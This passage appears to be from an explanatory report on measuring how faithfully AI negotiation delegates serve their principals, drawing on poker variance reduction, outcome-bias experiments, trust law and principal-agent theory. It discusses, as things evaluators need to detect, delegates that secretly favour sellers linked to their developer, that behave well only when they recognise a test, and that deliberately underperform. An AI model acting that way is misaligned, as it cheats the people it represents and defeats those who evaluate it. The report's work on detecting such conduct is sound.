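The average of 40 must come from outside the sample, for example from a simulator's settings or a long sales record. If the evaluator calculates it from the same 32 sellers, the correction cancels out.

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula. Let *v* be the result of a negotiation, *w* the control variate, *ω* its known average and *c* a constant. The corrected result is

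*v* − *c*(*w* − *ω*).

The term in brackets averages zero, so the correction doesn't change the expected result for any fixed *c*. The variance is lowest when *c* is the covariance of *v* and *w* divided by the variance of *w*. It then falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value, where *ρ* is the correlation between *v* and *w*. In the seller example, the covariance and the variance of *w* are both 400, so the best *c* is 1. The correlation is 0.71, so the variance halves.

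### AIVAT

Poker researchers developed a more powerful version because luck hides so much in their game. In a 2015 match, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which is a huge margin. After 80,000 hands, the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that corrects for the players' random choices as well as the cards:

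1. The evaluator chooses a value function, which estimates a player's expected winnings from any situation in the game.
2. For each card dealt, the evaluator adds the average estimate over all the cards that could have come, minus the estimate for the one that did. A lucky card therefore lowers the player's score and an unlucky one raises it.
3. The evaluator makes the same correction for each random choice by a player whose strategy is known.
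4. The evaluator also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to act in the same way with each. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so its behaviour would have been the same.

The corrections average to zero even if the value function is poor, but a better value function removes more noise. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from about 26 chips to 8, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same precision.

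The method can remove all the noise for the bungling delegate if the evaluator knows that this delegate loses a third of its deals with low-cost sellers. Correcting for the luck of whether a deal is lost replaces the gain of 60 or 0 from a low-cost seller with the average, 40. Correcting for the seller's type then subtracts 20 if the cost is low and adds 20 if it is high. Every negotiation then gives exactly 20, because the evaluator has calculated the policy's value instead of sampling it.

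Nobody can write down a language model's strategy in this way, but an evaluator can estimate the model's probabilities by running it many times from the same point in a conversation. The evaluator already knows a scripted counterpart's probabilities. If the counterpart is human and the evaluator can't rerun the delegate, the evaluator can correct only for chance events with known odds.

The evaluator must choose the value function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why with 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and its human opponents. By fitting the value function to those hands, they could produce statistically significant evidence either that every player had won or that every player had lost.

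### Replaying the same scenarios

An evaluator can compare two delegates using fewer sellers if both delegates face the same ones. Suppose the evaluator compares the bungling delegate with a reliable one that also offers 40. The difference of 10 reaches two standard errors at 68 sellers per delegate if the samples are separate, but at 20 sellers in total if both delegates face the same ones.

According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), if two sets of results have similar variances and a correlation of *ρ*, pairing them gives the same precision as 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as many unpaired runs. The two delegates' results have a correlation of 0.71, which gives the 3.4-fold saving in runs above. Pairing makes the comparison noisier if the correlation is negative, as it might be if one delegate did well mainly with hurried sellers and the other mainly with patient ones.

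In a simulation, the evaluator can also reuse the random numbers that determine the counterpart's behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues do. This removes only part of the noise, because the counterpart's replies diverge once the delegates make different offers.

Averaging several runs of each delegate in the same scenario reduces the remaining noise from randomness in its choices. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison of language models than the choice of questions does. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores typically had to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

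Repetition is most useful when scenarios are scarce and extra runs are easy. If the bungling delegate negotiates twice with each seller, the evaluator needs 24 sellers instead of 32, but 48 negotiations in total. Miller advises against making the model less random instead, because that changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variation between questions.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

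As the first section showed, averaging percentages can favour the wrong offer, and the problem is worst when bargaining ranges differ greatly in size. Suppose a principal values each of two items at 100, and the items cost their sellers 96 and 40. A cautious delegate buys them for 99 and 70. A tough delegate gets the first item for 96 but loses the second deal.

| | Cautious delegate | Tough delegate |
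|---|---|---|
| Gain where the range is 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gain where the range is 60 | 30 | 0 (no deal) |
| Mean share of the range | 37.5% | 50% |
| Mean share in closed deals only | 37.5% | 100% |
| Total gain divided by total range | 48% | 6% |

The tough delegate scores higher on both means, although its principal gains 4 instead of 31. The mean share gives a range of 4 the same weight as a range of 60, so gaining an extra 3 on the small deal raises the mean more than losing 30 on the large one lowers it. Leaving out failed deals makes the tough delegate look perfect.

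Scoring only closed deals also changes which model leads in the test by Zhang and colleagues. GLM-5.1 took 0.721 of the range in the deals it closed, compared with 0.699 for Claude Opus 4.6. When failed deals count as zero, Claude leads 0.694 to 0.686, though this difference is smaller than either score's margin of error.

Those scores are means of ratios. To estimate the policy gap, the evaluator should instead subtract the delegate's average gain from the best policy's, which is how the same paper defines its "optimality gap". Dividing total gains by total hindsight value also ranks delegates correctly if they all face the same scenarios. But a few large deals can dominate this ratio, so it may be noisy.

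A mean of ratios can still be the right measure for a principal who wants a decent share in most negotiations. Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2022), in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*, point out that a policy can do well against the prophet's average but badly against the best result available on a given occasion. A guarantee on the mean ratio limits how often this happens.

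### When the reservation price stays hidden

Outside a simulator, a counterpart rarely reveals its reservation price, even afterward, so the evaluator usually doesn't know the hindsight-optimal value or the odds that determine the best policy. There are three main ways to work around this.

As in Larsen's used-car study, a seller's offers and its responses to the buyer's offers put bounds on its reservation price. Suppose a seller comes down to 70, then walks away from an offer of 55. Its reservation price is between 55 and 70, so a principal who values the item at 100 lost a deal worth between 30 and 45. A closed deal gives wider bounds. If the seller accepts 65, the delegate might have overpaid by anything from 0 to 65.

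These bounds assume that people don't accept or walk away from deals against their own interests, and that their limits stay the same throughout. A seller who walks away as a bluff would break the first assumption. To keep limits stable, Freyberger and Larsen excluded eBay negotiations in which either side was bargaining with someone else at the same time, which removed 54% of their original data.

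Weak assumptions can leave very wide bounds. For one popular mobile phone, 27.6% of the eBay negotiations ended in a sale. If the only assumption is that people accept and refuse offers rationally, the share of negotiations in which the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did could be anywhere from 27.6% to 100%. The paper's preferred assumptions, which are of intermediate strength, raise the lower limit to 50.8%. One of them is that sellers who open higher *tend* to have higher reservation prices.

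Data can reveal when an assumption is too strong. When Freyberger and Larsen assumed that a seller who opens higher never has a lower reservation price, the lower bound rose above the upper bound for all 36 products, which is impossible. They also checked the bounds that did not rely on this assumption against the price thresholds some sellers had secretly given eBay for automatically accepting or declining offers. The thresholds were consistent with those bounds.

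Even good bounds on past negotiations may be of little use for predicting how a different policy would perform. Suppose a delegate has offered 80 to every seller and all of them accepted. The evaluator knows that each seller's cost is 40 or 80, but not how often each occurs. The policy gap could be anything from 0, if few sellers have a cost of 40, to 40, if all of them do. The delegate can narrow this range by offering 40 to some sellers chosen at random. If 18 out of 36 accept, the average gain from offering 40 is 30, two standard errors above the 20 it gets from offering 80. This works only if sellers respond to the trial offers as they would to a permanent policy.

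**Structural estimates.** An evaluator can also assume a model of how people's private values determine their behaviour and fit it to past negotiations. The evaluator can then use the fitted model to predict the results of offers that nobody made. Larsen did this with the used-car data.

*Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines 4,194 auctions in which the highest bid met the seller's minimum price but was below the minimum recommended by the paper's model. It estimates what sellers would have gained by refusing that bid and offering the item to the same bidder at the recommended price. Suppose the bid is 80, the recommended price is 100, and the item is worth 60 to the seller if it goes unsold. If the model predicts a 60% chance that the bidder accepts, refusing is worth 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84, or 4 more than the bid.

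Across all the auctions, the estimated gain is $11.9 million, or 11.8% of the revenue they actually produced. Varying one of the model's multipliers between 0.40 and 0.50 moves the estimate between $6.1 million and $15.8 million. The calculation assumes that the model has the right distribution of bidders' values, that a higher minimum wouldn't change the bidding, and that a bidder accepts any price below its value instead of holding out for a better one. The bidding records don't include the outcomes of negotiations, so they can't confirm these predictions.

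A paired trial can compare two delegates without estimating anyone's reservation price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI delegates traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The same people and items appeared in four parallel markets, and the deals from one of them were carried out. In two of the markets, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

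Forty-four items sold in both of these mixed markets, with Opus as the seller's delegate in one and Haiku in the other. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. If we treat Opus's policy as available to Haiku, a difference like this gives a lower bound on Haiku's policy gap. It doesn't show how far Opus's policy was from the best one.

Such a trial requires random assignment and identical instructions, and it should count failed deals as well as completed ones. The comparison of 44 items leaves out anything that failed to sell in either market. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell an item, though the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic cautions that its price estimates from completed deals might overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding promising opportunities.

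The result also depends on the other delegates in the market. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the two groups may have bought different items. An advantage measured against weak delegates could therefore shrink as their principals switch to stronger ones.

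## When is a shortfall a failure of fidelity?

Suppose an evaluator has enough data to show that a delegate always offers 80 to the seller whose cost is 40 or 80, and that its policy gap is 10. The evaluator still can't tell from these data why the delegate does this. It may have misread the market, reasoned badly or tried to benefit the seller. Whether it failed its principal also depends on what fidelity means. Fidelity in the narrow sense is loyalty, or pursuing the principal's interests, while the broad sense also requires competence.

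### The case against judging by results

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether the result ought to count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

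In another of the experiments, which is closer to the hindsight benchmark, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 15.1 on average if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. His decision and his winnings were the same in both cases. An auditor who marks down a delegate after learning that the seller would have taken less may be making the same mistake as the students.

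The bias also affects whom people trust to act for them. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and that each red card drawn would win them $20 each. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck, switched to the known one, and won both times. Thirteen students became more willing to let that person decide again and one became less willing. When the same choices lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. The student who lost had made the better decision, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay.

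*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found larger effects, of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still about 0.6 among people who said results should not count.

Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019) tested whether the bias survives when real money is at stake. A principal won $6 if a die landed on a winning number. The die started with one winning number, and a player in the delegate's role could buy up to four more for $0.50 each. The principal saw how many the delegate had bought and could then pay to reduce the delegate's earnings by up to $4.

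For the same purchase, principals who had seen a winning roll punished the delegate $0.67 less than those who had seen a losing one. Each extra number the delegate bought reduced the punishment by only $0.36. When principals had to decide before seeing the roll, each extra number reduced it by $0.57, though the difference between $0.36 and $0.57 was only marginally significant.

Third parties with no stake in the roll were as biased by it, relative to their response to effort, as the principals were. They also guessed that lucky delegates bought more numbers in other rounds, as if a good roll were evidence of character. Nearly 90% of principals chose to look at the roll before deciding on a punishment when looking was free, and 30% did when they had to pay. Delegates who controlled this information revealed 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones. An evaluator can guard against bias and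 selective reporting by scoring a delegate's conduct before seeing the results and not letting the delegate choose which results to report.

Outcome bias can also push delegates towards worse policies. Loewenfeld, in a seminar abstract for the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, predicts that biased principals can reward the option they like least if it usually pays more than the alternatives. Suppose 40% of sellers have low costs. In 60% of negotiations, offering 80 then does better than offering 40, but it gains only 20 on average, compared with 24 for offering 40. A principal who praises whichever offer turned out better will therefore praise offering 80 more often, even though it gains less on average.

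The prudent-investor rule in American trust law excludes hindsight when courts review how trustees manage other people's money. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes, courts judge a trustee's decision by the facts and circumstances at the time, "not by hindsight". The official comment adds that trustees are not insurers and that the standard is "ex ante, not ex post". The *Reviewing compliance* section of the North Carolina General Statutes has the same rule.

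The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Reviewing Compliance* goes further by directing courts to judge the trustee's conduct, not the return, and by providing that failure to match a financial index is not evidence of a breach. Without any foresight, a trustee could often have bought an index fund, so the rule excludes even a comparison with the results of a policy that was available at the time.

Courts look instead at how the trustee reached the decision. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reproduces official comments on the rule, which include a Californian case, *Estate of Collins*. The court held the trustees liable for losses because they lent money against undeveloped land without having it appraised and relied on an unaudited financial statement. The comments also tell courts to assess each investment as part of an overall strategy.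 Similarly, a delegate's offer of 40 can be part of a sensible policy even if a high-cost seller refuses it.

The experiments and the legal rule make a strong case that a bad result adds nothing to the assessment once the evaluator knows what the delegate knew and did. They don't settle what to do when the evaluator lacks this information, though Baron and Hershey accept that results are then fair evidence about the decision.

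### What results can reveal about conduct

A principal may be unable to see how carefully a delegate worked. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed how the principal should pay the delegate in this situation. The delegate dislikes both effort and risk, and the principal sees only a result that depends on effort and luck. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple version with two levels of effort. The best payment *s*(*x*) for a result *x* satisfies

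1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = *λ* + *μ*[1 − *f*(*x*, low)/*f*(*x*, high)].

Here *u*′ is how much the delegate values a little more money, which falls as its pay rises, and *λ* and *μ* are positive constants. The two *f* terms are the probabilities of the result under low and high effort. The delegate receives a bonus for a result more likely under high effort and a penalty for one more likely under low effort.

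The informativeness principle follows from this formula. An extra piece of information improves the contract if and only if it reveals something about the delegate's effort that the result alone doesn't. Holmstrom's proof takes a shortcut by checking only whether the delegate would gain from small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the analysis to cases where this shortcut fails, and gives a new condition that also covers large changes.

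The principle explains why a principal should want to know the seller's reservation price. A careful delegate offers 40 and closes every possible deal, while the bungling one from the previous section loses a third of its deals with low-cost sellers.

| What the principal learns | Probability if careful | Probability if bungling |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 40 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No deal, seller's cost unknown | 1/2 | 2/3 |
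| No deal, seller's cost was 80 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No deal, seller's cost was 40 | 0 | 1/6 |

When the seller's cost is unknown, a failed deal is weak evidence of carelessness. The failure proves carelessness if the cost was 40, but is no evidence of it if the cost was 80. Even when the cost is known, the hindsight-optimal deal is the wrong standard. At a cost of 80, the principal lost a deal worth 20 in hindsight, but a careful delegate was as likely to lose it as a careless one.

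The size of a loss may also be no evidence of fault. Holmström gives the example of a homeowner who can make a burglary less likely but can't affect how much the burglars take. The homeowner should pay a fixed amount towards the loss from any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest. Similarly, if care affects only whether a deal closes, losing a deal worth 600 is no stronger evidence of carelessness than losing one worth 60.

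A better result doesn't always indicate more effort, as Holmström also points out. Suppose a diligent delegate finds out the seller's cost and offers exactly that, so it gains 60 or 20 with equal probability. A lazy delegate offers 40 without research and gains 60 or nothing. A gain of 60 is equally likely with either delegate, but only the diligent one can gain 20, so the smaller gain is better evidence of diligence.

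This theory supports using results to set pay, but not treating a poor result as a sign of infidelity. In the model, the principal knows in advance how the delegate will respond to the contract, and so already knows that the delegate worked hard. Holmström notes that the best contract only looks as if the principal were drawing conclusions from the result. The principal pays the delegate less after bad luck because the threat of lower pay made the effort worthwhile.

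The case for judging a delegate by results is also weaker when the principal can observe its conduct. Holmstrom shows that a principal who sees the delegate's action can penalise the wrong action, and no longer needs to make the delegate bear the risk of a bad result. An AI delegate's principal can often keep every message and rerun the negotiation, so one result should count for less than it would with a human who negotiated in private. The principal may still be unable to tell the delegate's motive from its messages.

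### Can an evaluator bend the standard?

Another argument for hindsight is that it doesn't require a prior, which leaves the evaluator less room for manipulation. The policy gap for offering 80 depends on the odds, so an evaluator can excuse or blame the delegate by choosing the odds.

An honest evaluator can also misjudge the odds. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who told people how a situation had turned out and asked them what others would have predicted without knowing this. They rated the actual outcome as more likely than did people who really didn't know it. An evaluator who has learned that a seller's cost was 40 may therefore think a low cost was likely all along.

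These problems are reasons to control how evaluators choose the prior. Evaluators can rely on evidence the delegate could have reached and write down the odds before seeing any results. Trust law restricts the choice in a similar way, since courts judge a trustee by what other prudent trustees in the same position would have done. These limits don't require the delegate to have known the seller's secret.

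The hindsight-optimal benchmark also requires judgment, because the evaluator has to decide whether a seller's limit is its cost or the lowest price it would really accept.

### Why a delegate might offer 80

A policy gap avoids the main fault of the hindsight comparison, but it doesn't prove disloyalty. Several kinds of delegate might offer 80 even though the odds are even:

- **One that misjudges the odds.** If it believes that only a quarter of sellers have low costs, it expects to gain 15 from offering 40 and 20 from offering 80.
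- **One that reasons badly.** It may know that the odds are even but assume that a certain deal is always better than an uncertain one.
- **One that favours the seller.** Offering 80 gives the seller an average gain of 20, while offering 40 gives it nothing. If the delegate values each unit of the seller's gain at *w* units of its principal's, it compares 20 + 20*w* with 30, and prefers to offer 80 when *w* is above one half.

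A delegate can favour the seller without being bribed. If it cares equally about both sides, it would prefer 80 to 40 because every deal goes through at 80, which raises the average joint gain from 30 to 40. Its motive may be admirable, but the principal did not hire it to be impartial.

The offer of 80 may even be right. The policy gap of 10 compares only average gains, but a risk-averse principal will accept a lower average in return for more certainty. Suppose the value of a gain to the principal is its square root, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Offering 80 is then worth √20, or 4.47, and offering 40 is worth half of √60, or 3.87. To this principal, offering 40 is worth the same as a certain gain of 15, which is less than the 20 gained by offering 80.

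This defence is weaker than it looks, because few principals have nothing else at stake. If the square root applies to the principal's total wealth, 40 is the better offer whenever the principal has more than 2.5 units of other wealth. Repeated negotiations have a similar effect. With two sellers and no other wealth, offering 80 to both is worth √40 = 6.32. Offering 40 to both is worth 6.61 on average, because the principal is less likely to end up with nothing than with one seller. The best plan, worth 6.91, is to offer the first seller 40, then offer the second 80 if the first refuses and 40 otherwise.

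The same considerations apply in trust law. The Maine bill includes the beneficiaries' other resources among its factors, if the trustee knows of them. According to the comments, a trust supporting an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one accumulating money for a young heir to a fortune.

An evaluator should therefore find out how the principal feels about risk before calculating the ex-ante optimal policy. If a delegate offers 80 because it is risk-averse but its principal is not, the delegate has still made a mistake.

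### Loyalty and competence

On the narrow view of fidelity, only the delegate that favours the seller is unfaithful. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) formalises this idea by defining a delegate's divergence as its own objective minus its principal's welfare. A delegate whose objective is its principal's welfare therefore has no divergence, however badly it negotiates.

On the broad view, delegates that misjudge the odds or reason badly may also be unfaithful, if a competent delegate would have avoided their mistakes. Trust law is broad in this way, but it keeps the duty of prudence separate from the duty of loyalty. According to the comments in the Maine bill, a trustee who puts the trust's money into a second mortgage on the trustee's own property breaches the duty of loyalty, even though second mortgages are not forbidden investments. A policy gap of zero therefore doesn't prove loyalty,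 because a delegate could make the ex-ante optimal offer to a company that its developer secretly owns.

The law's standard of competence depends on who the trustee is. Courts compare a professional trustee with a prudent professional and an amateur with a prudent amateur. A trustee who gets the job by claiming special expertise must show it. If the same approach applied to AI delegates, a product sold as an expert negotiator would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant.

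Microsoft Research's test of AI delegates, SocialReasoning-Bench, covers only part of the broad view. The company describes the test's two scores as measuring the duty of care, and it interprets a diligent process with a poor outcome as a capability gap, not negligence. None of the benchmark's four categories identifies disloyalty. A buyer's delegate that favored the seller could gather all the relevant information, open with a low offer and then give in, and this would look much like a lack of skill.

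A principal choosing a delegate needs the broad view because losing 10 is equally bad whatever the cause. The narrow view is more useful for deciding what to do next, because better information or training should help a loyal delegate that makes mistakes but may make a disloyal one more harmful. For example, a delegate that secretly works for the seller could use a better estimate of its principal's limit to push the price closer to 100.

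Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the two qualities mathematically. Each delegate has its own payoffs, which may differ from its principal's. The definitions are:

- Alignment measures how similar the delegate's preferences are to its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Capability measures how well the delegate pursues its own preferences, given what the other players do. It is 1 for the best possible reply and 0 for the worst.

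In a simplified version of the seller example, the delegate can make no offer, offer 40 or offer 80. These options are worth 0, 30 and 20 to the principal. A delegate that gives the seller's gain 0.6 times the weight of its principal's would value them at 0, 30 and 32.

To calculate alignment, the evaluator first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the set's average from each payoff, then divide the results by their overall size. When there are only a few options that count equally, that size is the square root of the sum of the squared results. The distance between the two rescaled sets is 0.39, and alignment is 1 minus half of that, or 0.81.

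| Delegate | Offer | Alignment | Capability | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal and capable | 40 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Loyal but mistaken | 80 | 1 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Capable but favours the seller | 80 | 0.81 | 1 | 20 |

The last two delegates behave identically and leave their principal with the same shortfall. Sourbut and colleagues prove that alignment and capability can occur in any combination, so neither can be inferred from a high score on the other.

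They also derive an upper limit on how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best achievable level when several delegates interact. This limit depends on how misaligned the delegates are, how many mistakes they make individually and how badly they cooperate. Even if every delegate is perfectly aligned and capable, the principals as a group can lose almost everything there is to lose, because each delegate serves a different person. A poor joint result, such as a missed trade in the sealed-offer game, is therefore not evidence that either delegate was unfaithful.

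In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, but they assumed that the evaluator could see the payoffs of both the principals and the delegates. Disloyalty may be harder to detect in a real negotiation, where an evaluator sees an offer of 80 but not the value the delegate places on the seller's gain.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

Some acts are wrong under any prior and any attitude to risk, so the evaluator can identify them without calculating an optimal policy. For example, paying 110 for an item worth 100 is worse than walking away. Offering 90 to the 40-or-80 seller is worse than offering 80, because both types of seller would have accepted 80. Microsoft Research describes a case from its calendar task in which GPT-4.1 accepted the first meeting time offered without checking the calendar, although the principal already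 had a meeting then.

Acts like these show a failure in the broad sense, but usually not the motive behind it. The loss-making contracts that weaker models accepted in Liang and Xu's supply-chain study look more like miscalculation than disloyalty. The evaluator must also count every consequence of the act, since a buyer might sensibly overpay once to keep a valuable supplier. Secret self-dealing, however, breaches the duty of loyalty whatever the price. The main weakness of this test is that it misses moderate failures, so a delegate that always offers 80 would pass.

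Giving the delegate the information it lacked can rule out ignorance as the cause of the shortfall. The next table shows what three delegates that normally offer 80 would do if the evaluator told them the odds or the seller's actual cost.

| Delegate | Told nothing | Told that the odds are even | Told that the cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that low costs are rare | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Always prefers a certain deal | 80 | 80 | 40 |
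| Values the seller's gain at 0.6 of the principal's | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Telling the delegates the odds shows which one was misinformed, but not which of the other two reasons badly and which favours the seller.

All three delegates look faithful when they are told the seller's cost. Once the third delegate knows that the seller will take 40, offering a higher price no longer saves any deals. It only moves money from the principal to the seller, and this delegate still values the principal's money more than the seller's. A good score with full information therefore doesn't prove that a delegate is loyal.

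A bad score is more revealing when the delegate has full information, because missing information can't explain it. The delegate may still be unable to use that information, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to be when Zhang and colleagues told it the counterpart's type.

An evaluator can separate poor reasoning from favouritism by changing who benefits from the offer. Suppose the delegate negotiates with two groups of sellers and knows that their costs follow the same probability distribution, but only one group has a commercial link to the delegate's developer. If the delegate offers 80 to the linked sellers and 40 to the others, a general inability to negotiate can't explain the difference. The evaluator can also keep the same seller and change the principal, to see whether the delegate works harder for some people than for others.

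Both comparisons require the evaluator to assign sellers or principals at random, and the delegate must have no legitimate reason to treat them differently. If linked sellers had higher costs more often, offering them 80 could be correct. A delegate that is equally generous to every seller would pass, and so would one that recognised the test and behaved well only during it.

Swapping roles can reveal a delegate's general preference for sellers. Suppose the delegate now represents a seller whose item costs nothing to supply, and the buyer would pay 20 or 60 with equal probability. This is the original problem in reverse, and asking for 60 corresponds to offering 40.

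- A delegate that favours sellers asks for 60, although it overpaid as a buyer.
- A delegate that always prefers a certain deal asks for 20.
- A delegate that values any counterpart's gain at 0.6 of its principal's also asks for 20.

The swap therefore separates a bias towards sellers from a general weakness, but can't show whether that weakness comes from caution or from sympathy for the other side. One role may also be harder than the other. Liang and Xu found that swapping two models' roles changed how they split the gain, so the evaluator should check whether the delegate's results change more than other delegates' results do in the same swap.

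An evaluator can also compare a delegate with its own best performance, as Sourbut and colleagues do to estimate capability. For each situation, they divide the payoff a delegate obtained by the highest payoff they have seen it obtain when the other players behaved the same way. The lowest of these ratios is an upper limit on the delegate's capability, provided that payoffs are never negative and there are enough observations. They use the delegate's own payoffs, but an evaluator measuring fidelity can use the principal's. If a delegate averages 20 in ordinary use and 30 when told to get the best price it can, it normally obtains at most two thirds of what it could.

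In Microsoft Research's tests, instructions to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's average score in the calendar task by 0.21, and also raised its marketplace score. Inability therefore can't explain that part of its original shortfall in the calendar task. But GPT-5.4 wasn't necessarily disloyal before. It may have assumed that the user wanted a quick or friendly agreement, or overlooked options that the new instructions led it to consider.

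The evaluator should again compare averages, because a delegate's best single negotiation may show only that it met a low-cost seller. The comparison also fails if the delegate never performs well. Sourbut and colleagues point out that if a delegate's capability is fixed, an evaluator may never see the better alternatives. A delegate that deliberately performed badly in every test would look the same as one that couldn't do better.

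Combining the tests gives stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose a delegate knows that the odds are even for all sellers, offers 40 to most of them, and repeatedly offers 80 to those linked to its developer. It isn't misinformed about the odds, and its other offers show that it is neither too cautious nor unable to find the best price. The remaining explanations involve the link itself, such as a hidden instruction or a preference for those sellers picked up in training. On the narrow view, either would be a failure of loyalty, even if nobody intended it.
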